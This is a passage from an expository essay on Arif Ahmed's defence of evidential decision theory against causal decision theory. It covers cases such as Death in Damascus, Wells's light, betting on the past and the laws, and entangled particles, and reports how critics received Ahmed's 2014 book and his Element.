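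Lu also has an argument that grants Death his powers. Suppose you are taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them by watching your muscles and face. You have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick at the last instant, but it leaves a small scar on your hand. You should obviously use it, and CDT implies this too, because the goalkeeper can then no longer benefit from what he has seen. Now suppose that the goalkeeper is just as successful, but as soon as you step onto the pitch he decides which way to dive and closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now only give you a scar. He suspects that people who want to toss the coin are imagining the first goalkeeper, although Death is like the second because he has already made his appointment.

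This is a plausible account of why the coin appeals to some people, but an evidentialist can disagree about the second goalkeeper. If 99% of ordinary kicks fail against him and half of randomised kicks succeed, she will accept the scar. Lu expects causal theorists to "fare badly" against Death if the case is coherent and they can't randomise on their own. He blames the situation rather than the theory, as causal theorists usually do with Newcomb's problem.

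Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, asks what happens if Death's abilities vary. Ahmed assumes that Death can't predict the coin but can predict how you will break a tie if you remain undecided. Schwarz goes through all four combinations. These are the average scores if Death's predictions are perfect and the fee is 1:

| What Death can predict | Causal theorist, undecided between cities | Evidentialist |
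|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in Ahmed's version. But its losses in the first two rows depend on assuming that an evidentialist can't also leave the matter to a tie-break. If she can, she will, because doing so has a news value of 5 in both rows.

Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided in Ahmed's version. If Death can foresee the tie-break, indecision means certain death, so any definite choice looks better. But no definite choice is stable. If you are sure you will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and vice versa. If you are sure you will toss the coin, Death's location is no longer related to which city you prefer, so you could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and save the fee. No option is then acceptable under CDT, which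 Schwarz admits is "a little awkward".

He makes this easier to accept by increasing the penalty for tossing the coin to the loss of your arms. Once you are confident that you will toss it, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer an even chance of surviving with your arms intact. Schwarz suggests that people favour the coin because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that going straight to either city is not. But he also says that, if CDT needs a further rule for choosing among unstable options, the natural one would select the coin. With that rule, a causal theorist would do what Ahmed recommends.

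Some people who reject EDT have also been persuaded by Ahmed's case. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), take it to show that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave something out, and use it to motivate functional decision theory. On that theory, you should choose as though you were determining what your decision procedure outputs everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's model of you. Ahmed's case could therefore defeat CDT without establishing EDT.

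### Harmony

The Element's third claim, which Ahmed discusses under the heading "Harmony", is that EDT evaluates future options in the same way as present ones. It can do this because every proposition has a news value, including propositions about what you will do tomorrow.

Suppose a causal theorist will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a predictor who filled the boxes last week. Today he would be glad to learn that he will take only the opaque box, because he could then expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. Yet tomorrow he will judge that choice a mistake and think it right to take both boxes, even though he will have learned nothing relevant about them and will want money just as much. An evidentialist also hopes today that she will take one box, but she will still favour that choice tomorrow and make it.

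The causal theorist can reply that his decisions, as opposed to his hopes, are consistent. If someone offered today to bind him to taking one box tomorrow, he would refuse, since the boxes are already full or empty and the commitment would cost him $1,000. He has always distinguished good news from a good choice, so it will not trouble him that the two differ for tomorrow's choice as well as today's.

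This reply fails if the predictor hasn't acted yet. Suppose the predictor will examine him tonight. Binding himself today to take only one box would help cause the million dollars to be in it, so under CDT he should do so, and should even pay to do so. Tomorrow, once the boxes are filled, he will wish he were free to take both. In this case his decisions conflict as well as his hopes. An evidentialist needs no commitment because she will take one box anyway.

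But the harmony in EDT is between options assessed at the same time, with the same evidence. It doesn't guarantee that a person will still agree with her earlier preferences after learning something new. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay to choose without looking. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, since her choice can then tell her nothing more about the contents. She knows this beforehand, so looking is a sign that the box is empty. If the predictor is 90% accurate for each choice, her news values before looking are

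V(pay, then one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 − fee = $900,000 − fee

V(look, then two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

so she should pay up to $799,000 to remain ignorant. This violates a principle that the statistician I. J. Good proved under more ordinary assumptions, that it is never irrational to gather free evidence before deciding. It is also an example of the inconsistency that Schwarz associates with breaking his principle about preferences. The evidentialist's favourite plan is to look and then take one box, but she can't carry it out, because looking will change her mind.

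### Paying not to see a light

Evidentialists end up richer than causal theorists in that problem, even after paying. Wells wanted a case in which evidentialists end up poorer and can't blame the predictor for giving them worse opportunities. He agrees with causal theorists that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor gives some people worse opportunities than others. It is as if an observer put a million dollars in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who took one box would be much richer than a green-eyed person who took both, but his decision would still have cost him $1,000.

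In Wells's case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying looks absurd, because it doesn't affect what is inside. A predictor has already guessed whether you will pay. A light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects you to take it for free, and off if the box contains the bill and the predictor expects you to pay. Otherwise, another coin toss determines whether the light is on. You can see the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

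If the predictor is perfect, these are the chances that the box contains the cheque once you have seen the light:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| You will pay for the box | 100% | 33% |
| You will take it for free | 67% | 0% |

When the light is on, paying has a news value of $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000, compared with about $2,667 for taking the box for free. When the light is off, the values are about −$3,667 for paying and −$4,000 for not paying. An evidentialist who sees whether the light is on will therefore pay $3,000 for the box either way. Wells gets the same result with a predictor who is 99% reliable.

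Before she sees the light, her choice is no evidence of what is in the box, since the predictor has no influence on its contents. Taking it for free is then worth $1,000 on average and paying for it is worth −$2,000. She expects to pay if she looks, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causal theorist looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, for an average gain of $1,000. Both have the same chance of getting the cheque. Wells finds no way to avoid this result and concludes, "I say goodbye to evidential decision theory."

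An evidentialist could avoid the loss if she could commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causal theorist can't commit herself either and still does better, so the inability to commit can't explain why the evidentialist does worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed answers that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. He adds his own case, in which the two have equal opportunities and causal theorists do worse. The central objection, as Weatherson explains it, is that the two people are in different situations when they decide whether to look. The evidentialist knows that she will later follow EDT, and the causal theorist knows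 that she will later follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen.

The figures support Ahmed here. When the evidentialist decides whether to look, she can expect −$1,000 if she doesn't and −$2,000 if she does. For the causal theorist, the figures are −$1,000 and +$1,000. Each chooses the better of her two prospects. But this is much like Lewis's defence of two-boxers, who make the best of worse options. Weatherson makes the related point against Ahmed that the one-boxer and the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs, since one expects a full box and the other an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use the comparison in Newcomb's problem. Wells could add that the evidentialist's poor prospects come from her own later decision, whereas a predictor is responsible for the two-boxer's.

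### Weatherson's coins and signals

Weatherson's own case is meant to avoid Ahmed's objection. A fair coin lands, and you see the result but a demon doesn't. You then announce "Up" or "Down", and the demon guesses how the coin landed. He wants to be right. Before the game, he made an almost perfect prediction of your strategy, meaning what you would announce after heads and what you would announce after tails. Your payoffs are:

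| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, you should say Up on any theory, because Up gets you at least 40 and Down gets you nothing. The demon knows this. What you should do after tails depends on his prediction. If he expected you to say Up after tails as well, he learns nothing about the coin from hearing Up, so he guesses at random and you average 34. If you surprise him with Down, he also guesses at random, and you average 22. If he expected Down after tails, he will infer tails from hearing Down, and you will get 44. Saying Up would mislead him into guessing heads, and you would get 40.

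Since the demon almost always predicts correctly, an evidentialist compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and says Down. Her announcements therefore always reveal how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal theories disagree with each other here, because neither announcement is better under both predictions. Weatherson concentrates on J. Dmitri Gallow's theory, which in a case like this one amounts to adding up each option's payoffs under the two predictions. Up scores 34 + 40 = 74 and Down scores 22 + 44 = 66, so Gallow's follower says Up. He says Up after heads too, so the demon can only guess. All four payoffs for Up are then equally likely, and their average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. The causal theories of Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson give the same advice as EDT, while those of Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either announcement.

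Weatherson argues that the evidentialist can't explain this loss the way Ahmed explained the last one. After tails, the evidentialist and Gallow's follower differ only in what they now choose. They have the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads and what the demon would have predicted about it.

Even so, Weatherson writes that his paper is "very much not an argument against EDT". His target is the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which would count against EDT here and in its favour in Newcomb's problem. He shows that its verdicts can be arbitrary by replacing the payoff of 400 with an unknown amount x. Gallow's follower then averages (108 + x) ÷ 4, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. But x is a payoff after heads, when both players say Up anyway, and it is irrelevant under either theory after tails. The verdict between the two theories would thus depend on a number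 that has no bearing on the only decision they disagree about.

The evidentialist would take x into account if she could choose her whole strategy before the coin landed. Always saying Up would then have a news value of 127, and she would prefer it. Once she has seen tails, she can no longer win the 400, and Down is better news. As with Wells's light, she loses money because new evidence changes what she wants to do.

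CDT has similar trouble. In Arntzenius's baseball case, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Wells points out that a causal theorist can't count on backing the Yankees every time, as she was supposed to. Suppose the predictor has told her that she will lose. If she expects to back one team, she must expect that team to lose, so the other looks better. Knowing that this will happen, she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as an evidentialist would. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes that orthodox CDT, like EDT, can forbid people to accept free evidence, though he argues that a modified causal theory does better. Schwarz describes cases in which some forms of CDT recommend plans that their followers can't rationally carry out. The problem may be more general still. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential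 choice* (2024), the assumptions used to show that a theory is inconsistent over time would show the same of any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

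## The 2014 book and the response of critics

Critics have mostly argued with Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, rather than with the Element. The 2014 book runs to 250 pages, and its preface begins, "Causality is a pointless superstition." Ahmed says he will concentrate on "pointless". He takes it for granted that causes exist and asks whether beliefs about them play any special role in decisions. His argument that they don't consists largely, he says, of "schemes for extracting money" from people who think they do. The book is therefore organised around decisions that CDT allegedly gets wrong, whereas the Element is organised around the advice that EDT gives.

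The 2014 book and the Element both explain news value and Newcomb's problem. The Bolker–Jeffrey axioms, which have a section in the 2014 book's second chapter, reappear in the Element's last appendix. The earlier book's medical and psychological cases partly overlap with "Self-Signalling", and a section on inconsistency over time anticipates "Harmony". Randomisation seems to be new, since no chapter or section of the 2014 book is about it. Ahmed published the coin toss against Death in a separate article in 2014. The Element has no chapter on Leonard Savage's decision theory, which opens the 2014 book, or on determinism or quantum mechanics. Its bibliography also omits the papers in which Ahmed first published his arguments on the last two subjects. So a reader who knows only the Element may never meet the argument from determinism, which even Schwarz, a causal theorist, considers a powerful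 challenge.

In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz is less impressed by the attack on causation. He shares Ahmed's distrust of causation as a basic ingredient of reality but denies that CDT needs it. He prefers a version that asks what would be true if you chose each option. In that version, causation is only a rough guide to which facts to hold fixed when you imagine choosing differently.

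Ahmed also argues that CDT is harder to apply because it requires very detailed hypotheses about what depends on what. Schwarz replies that this is because Ahmed starts with preferences about what would be good news, which make EDT easy to state and CDT laborious. Starting with preferences about what it would be good to make true, as James Joyce does, reverses this. Schwarz still grants that EDT is conceptually simpler.

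### Betting on the past

Suppose you believe that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything you do, and that you nevertheless choose freely. You must take one of two bets on a proposition P, signalling your choice by raising or lowering your hand. Ahmed gives these payoffs in a draft called *Causal Decision Theory is false*:

| | P is true | P is false |
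|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower your hand | $1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the world was in a state on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, that, given the actual laws, leads to your lowering your hand now. If p is your credence in P, the causal values are

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your hand is worth $9 more whatever p is, because nothing you do now affects the distant past. But if you raise your hand, the past can't have been one that leads to your lowering it, so P is false and you lose $1. If you lower your hand, P is true and you win $1. The news values are therefore −1 for raising and +1 for lowering, and EDT recommends lowering your hand, which is certain to win. Ahmed points out that a bookmaker could keep taking a dollar from a hand-raiser indefinitely.

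The exact content of P matters. Ahmed first introduces it as the proposition that the past *causes* you to take the second bet. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, objects that you could make this false by raising your hand, so CDT would also favour lowering it. The theories disagree only if P is about the remote past alone and the payoff depends on that past. A bookmaker who settles the bet by watching your hand is paying you to lower it, and you should do so on either theory.

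Schwarz therefore leaves the bookmaker out. In his version, you strongly want P to be true, for whatever reason, and you also like raising your hand. This version looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with P as the prediction, and he is inclined to raise his hand. Paul Weirich (2015), reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, makes a similar comparison with a predictor who never errs. The hand-raiser loses a dollar, but since P is false, she would have lost ten by lowering her hand.

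Ahmed anticipates the comparison. He reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred the winning bet, including causal theorists, who insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend the other one. He adds that plenty of sensible people are determinists, whereas only an odd person would believe in a perfect predictor. But his survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who pictured a bookmaker watching their hand had good reason to lower it whichever theory is right.

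### Betting on the laws

The companion case is harder for causal theorists to accept. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) discusses a version in which you are a scientist finishing a paper on a system of deterministic laws, L. Your evidence makes you almost certain that L is true. You can endorse or deny L, and you care only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. Obviously you should endorse L, and EDT implies the same.

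A common form of CDT values each option here by your credence that you would be right if you chose it. To work out what would happen if you chose differently, David Lewis considered worlds that match ours until just before the choice, when a "small miracle", a tiny breach of our laws, changes what you do. On that account, denying L would be right whenever endorsing it would be. There are two ways for endorsing L to be right:

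- You do endorse L, and L is true. The past and L together settled that you would. If you had denied L, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and your denial correct.
- You deny L, but if you had endorsed it, L would have been true. In that case the actual past, together with L, leads to your endorsing L. Since you didn't endorse it, L is actually false, and your denial is correct.

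You must therefore be at least as confident that you would be right to deny L as that you would be right to endorse it. So CDT permits you to deny a theory you are almost certain is true, and requires you to deny it if someone offers you a penny to do so.

Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that this is the wrong advice. He had identified the source of the problem in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). A causal theorist wants to hold fixed whatever you can't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. But under determinism, the past and the laws together settle your choice, so you can't hold both fixed while considering a different choice.

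### Changing the past, the laws or the theory

One solution is to keep the laws and let the past vary. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues that if you had blinked once more just now, the laws would have been the same and the remote past slightly different. The difference could be minute, because in our best deterministic theories a small enough change in the initial state keeps a world as close to ours as you like for any finite period. If CDT uses Dorr's account of "would", it recommends what Ahmed recommends in both cases. L would be true whatever you did, so you should endorse it, and P would be true if you lowered your hand, so you should lower it.

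Ahmed objects that such a theory no longer deserves to be called causal. Schwarz would still prefer it to EDT, but he has a similar worry. If you lowered your hand, the past would be as you want it, but not because you lowered your hand, so it is unclear why that should count in favour of lowering it. Williamson and Sandgren object on more practical grounds. Suppose your paper is about whether the universe was ever in a certain state, and you are almost certain that it was. If the past varies with your choice, the argument about L also applies to this claim, and CDT permits you to deny it.

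Another solution is not to treat the bets as genuine decisions. Williamson and Sandgren consider requiring that the facts about what your options would lead to not depend on which option you take. If the bet on the laws violates this requirement, CDT doesn't have to give a verdict. According to Schwarz, Joyce made a similar move in his 2016 review of the book, but ended up defending the verdict that you should deny L. Schwarz himself is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do in either case, because what would happen if you chose otherwise is undefined.

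This is awkward, as Ahmed points out in his draft, because if CDT doesn't apply to people whose acts the laws settle, then evidence for determinism is evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us. In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), he argues that CDT can escape the bet on the laws only by entailing incompatibilism, the view that determinism would rule out free choice.

Williamson and Sandgren would rather repair the theory, in one of two ways. One is to allow impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but you do what they rule out. The other is to interpret the bet as being on whether L holds in *this* world, a fact that would be the same even if you had acted differently. With either repair, the causal value of endorsing L is your credence that L is true.

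But both repairs also make the bet on the past a coherent decision, and CDT then recommends raising your hand. Williamson and Sandgren accept that this is a counterexample to standard CDT. They respond with Selective Causal Decision Theory, which ignores any outcome that you know would violate the actual laws. Winning $10 by raising your hand or losing $10 by lowering it would require such a violation. The remaining outcomes are losing $1 by raising your hand and winning $1 by lowering it, so you should lower it.

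This deals with the original bet, but another case in Ahmed's draft seems to survive it. Suppose the laws are only probabilistic. Some proposition Q about the remote past is 20% likely to be true if you raise your hand and 80% likely if you lower it. Raising your hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. Then

V(raise) = 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20

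V(lower) = 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20

CDT still favours raising your hand, which is $2 better whether or not Q is true. Since no outcome violates the laws, the selective theory has no outcomes to ignore and gives the same advice. A causal theorist could accept that advice, because the case is now very like Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. But then it is unclear why certainty should make so much difference.

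The dispute has continued without much reference to the Element. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) uses the bet on the laws as part of a dilemma for causalists like himself. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) proposes an account of "would" on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) answers Elga by appealing to how an option's causal value can change as you become more confident of taking it. In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (2024), McNamara accepts that the classic, counterfactual version of CDT is in trouble if the laws are deterministic. Causal theorists have revised their accounts of "would" in response to the bets, but not their view of Newcomb's problem. Williamson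 and Sandgren agree with Ahmed about both bets and remain causalists.

### Entangled particles

Ahmed's argument from quantum mechanics has fared worse. A source sends a pair of entangled particles to two detectors that can't influence each other. Each detector has a switch with three settings and displays either yes or no. The readings always match when the settings are the same, and match a quarter of the time when the settings are different. You choose two different settings and bet either that the readings will match, which pays $2, or that they will differ, which pays $1. The bets are worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so you should bet that they will differ.

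Ahmed argues that a causal theorist can end up betting on a match. Since neither detector influences the other, he thinks she should treat each reading as independent of the other detector's setting and reading. The readings could then always match at equal settings only if the reading for each setting were fixed in advance and the same at both detectors. With three settings and only two possible readings, at least two settings must share a reading. So at least one of the three pairs of different settings must produce a match, and she must think a match at least one-third likely for some pair. For that pair, the bet on a match is worth at least $2 × 1/3, or about $0.67, and the other bet is worth no more than that.

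The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that these assumptions contradict quantum mechanics, which predicts a match only a quarter of the time for every pair. Experiments have since confirmed the quantum predictions. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, conclude that a causal theorist should use the quantum probabilities like anyone else. They also argue that this is not a Newcomb problem, because your choice neither affects the outcome nor is evidence about it. EDT and CDT therefore recommend the same bet.

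Ahmed replies that the chances in CDT are supposed to measure causal influence, so they needn't match long-run frequencies. Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse*, doubts that there are any such chances. Suppose both switches were on the same setting, the experiment is over, and someone offers you a bet that the readings match. Buying the bet doesn't influence the readings, but it would be absurd to conclude that the chance of a match is only one half when the detectors already show the same reading. Koberinski and colleagues add that Bell's result already allows for chances that vary from one run to the next. These replies seem right. Ahmed's argument works only against a causal theorist who ignores well-tested physics, which CDT doesn't require.

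### Buttons and insurance

Other arguments in the book concern how a causal theorist's preferences fit together. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them dead unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you aren't, but you believe that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT seems to recommend pressing it, which strikes many people as reckless. Causal theorists can reply that as you lean towards pressing, you should become less confident that you aren't a psychopath.

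Ahmed tries to block this reply by adding a second button. It has the same effect as the first and costs a small fee to press, but pressing it is no sign of psychopathy. According to CDT, pressing the second button is better than doing nothing, and pressing the first is better than pressing the second because it saves the fee. Ahmed concludes that, according to CDT, pressing the first button must also be better than doing nothing.

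In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz answers that the value of pressing the first button depends on the alternatives. Suppose pressing it is worth −90 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you aren't. If you are a causal theorist and must press one of the buttons, you will expect to press the first, so you will think you are a psychopath and value pressing it at about −90. If you can do nothing instead, you should settle on a 10% inclination to press. Pressing is then worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Weirich agrees that preferences can change in this way when the options do.

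The final chapter adds a bet. Pressing a button now costs you $1 if a predictor expected you to press it and wins you $1 if not. Afterwards, before you learn what the prediction was, you can bet that it was correct, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. You believe that the predictor is right at least 75% of the time, so the bet looks worth taking. The totals are:

| | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
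|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you know that you will take the bet, and let q be your credence that the predictor expected you to press. Pressing has a causal value of −0.5 and not pressing has a causal value of 0.5 − 2q, so pressing has the higher causal value whenever q is above one half. A causal theorist who presses and then bets is certain to lose 50 cents. An evidentialist doesn't press, because not pressing is a sign that the predictor expected her not to.

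In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that q shouldn't stay fixed. As you become more confident that you won't press, you should also become more confident that the predictor expected this. You could settle on pressing (worth −$0.50), on not pressing (worth $0.50) or on being evenly undecided (worth $0). Schwarz thinks that CDT should require the best of these states, so you don't press and there is no sure loss. But he admits that a version of CDT that permits any stable state may allow the loss.

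Even someone who follows Schwarz's advice ends up with a plan that is 50 cents worse, in both columns, than pressing and not betting. Ahmed thinks this should embarrass anyone who takes both boxes on the grounds that doing so is $1,000 better whatever the prediction. Weirich answers that you directly control only your present choice, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. The reply is principled, but it limits the appeal to dominance to single choices, and an evidentialist may ask why the limit belongs there. She also ends up with the dominated plan, not pressing and then betting, but she never accepted the dominance principle.

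### How philosophers received the two books

Weirich defends CDT throughout his review, but he calls the 2014 book "very subtle and finely crafted" and recommends it to all decision theorists. He finds its new arguments ingenious and its objections to Frank Ramsey's view of deliberation strong. Ramsey held that when you deliberate, you must not treat your possible acts as evidence about the past. If he were right, even an evidentialist would take both boxes. Schwarz also sides with Ahmed against Ramsey. Joyce reviewed the book in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and H. Orri Stefánsson (2016) wrote an eleven-page essay review of it in *Philosophy of Science*.

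The Element seems to have had no full review. Cambridge's page for it listed 15 citations in August 2025. It has also had some readers outside academic philosophy. *An introduction to evidential decision theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, draws on Jeffrey and the Element to explain possible worlds, credence and news value. The post takes its motivation from papers by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who suggest that decision theory needs more study if smarter-than-human AI is to act in line with human interests. The post takes no position on that claim.

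It also departs from EDT on an important point by defining a state of the world as something whose probability doesn't depend on what you do. The formula for news value doesn't require this independence. A reader noticed that, under this definition, the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem are not a state.
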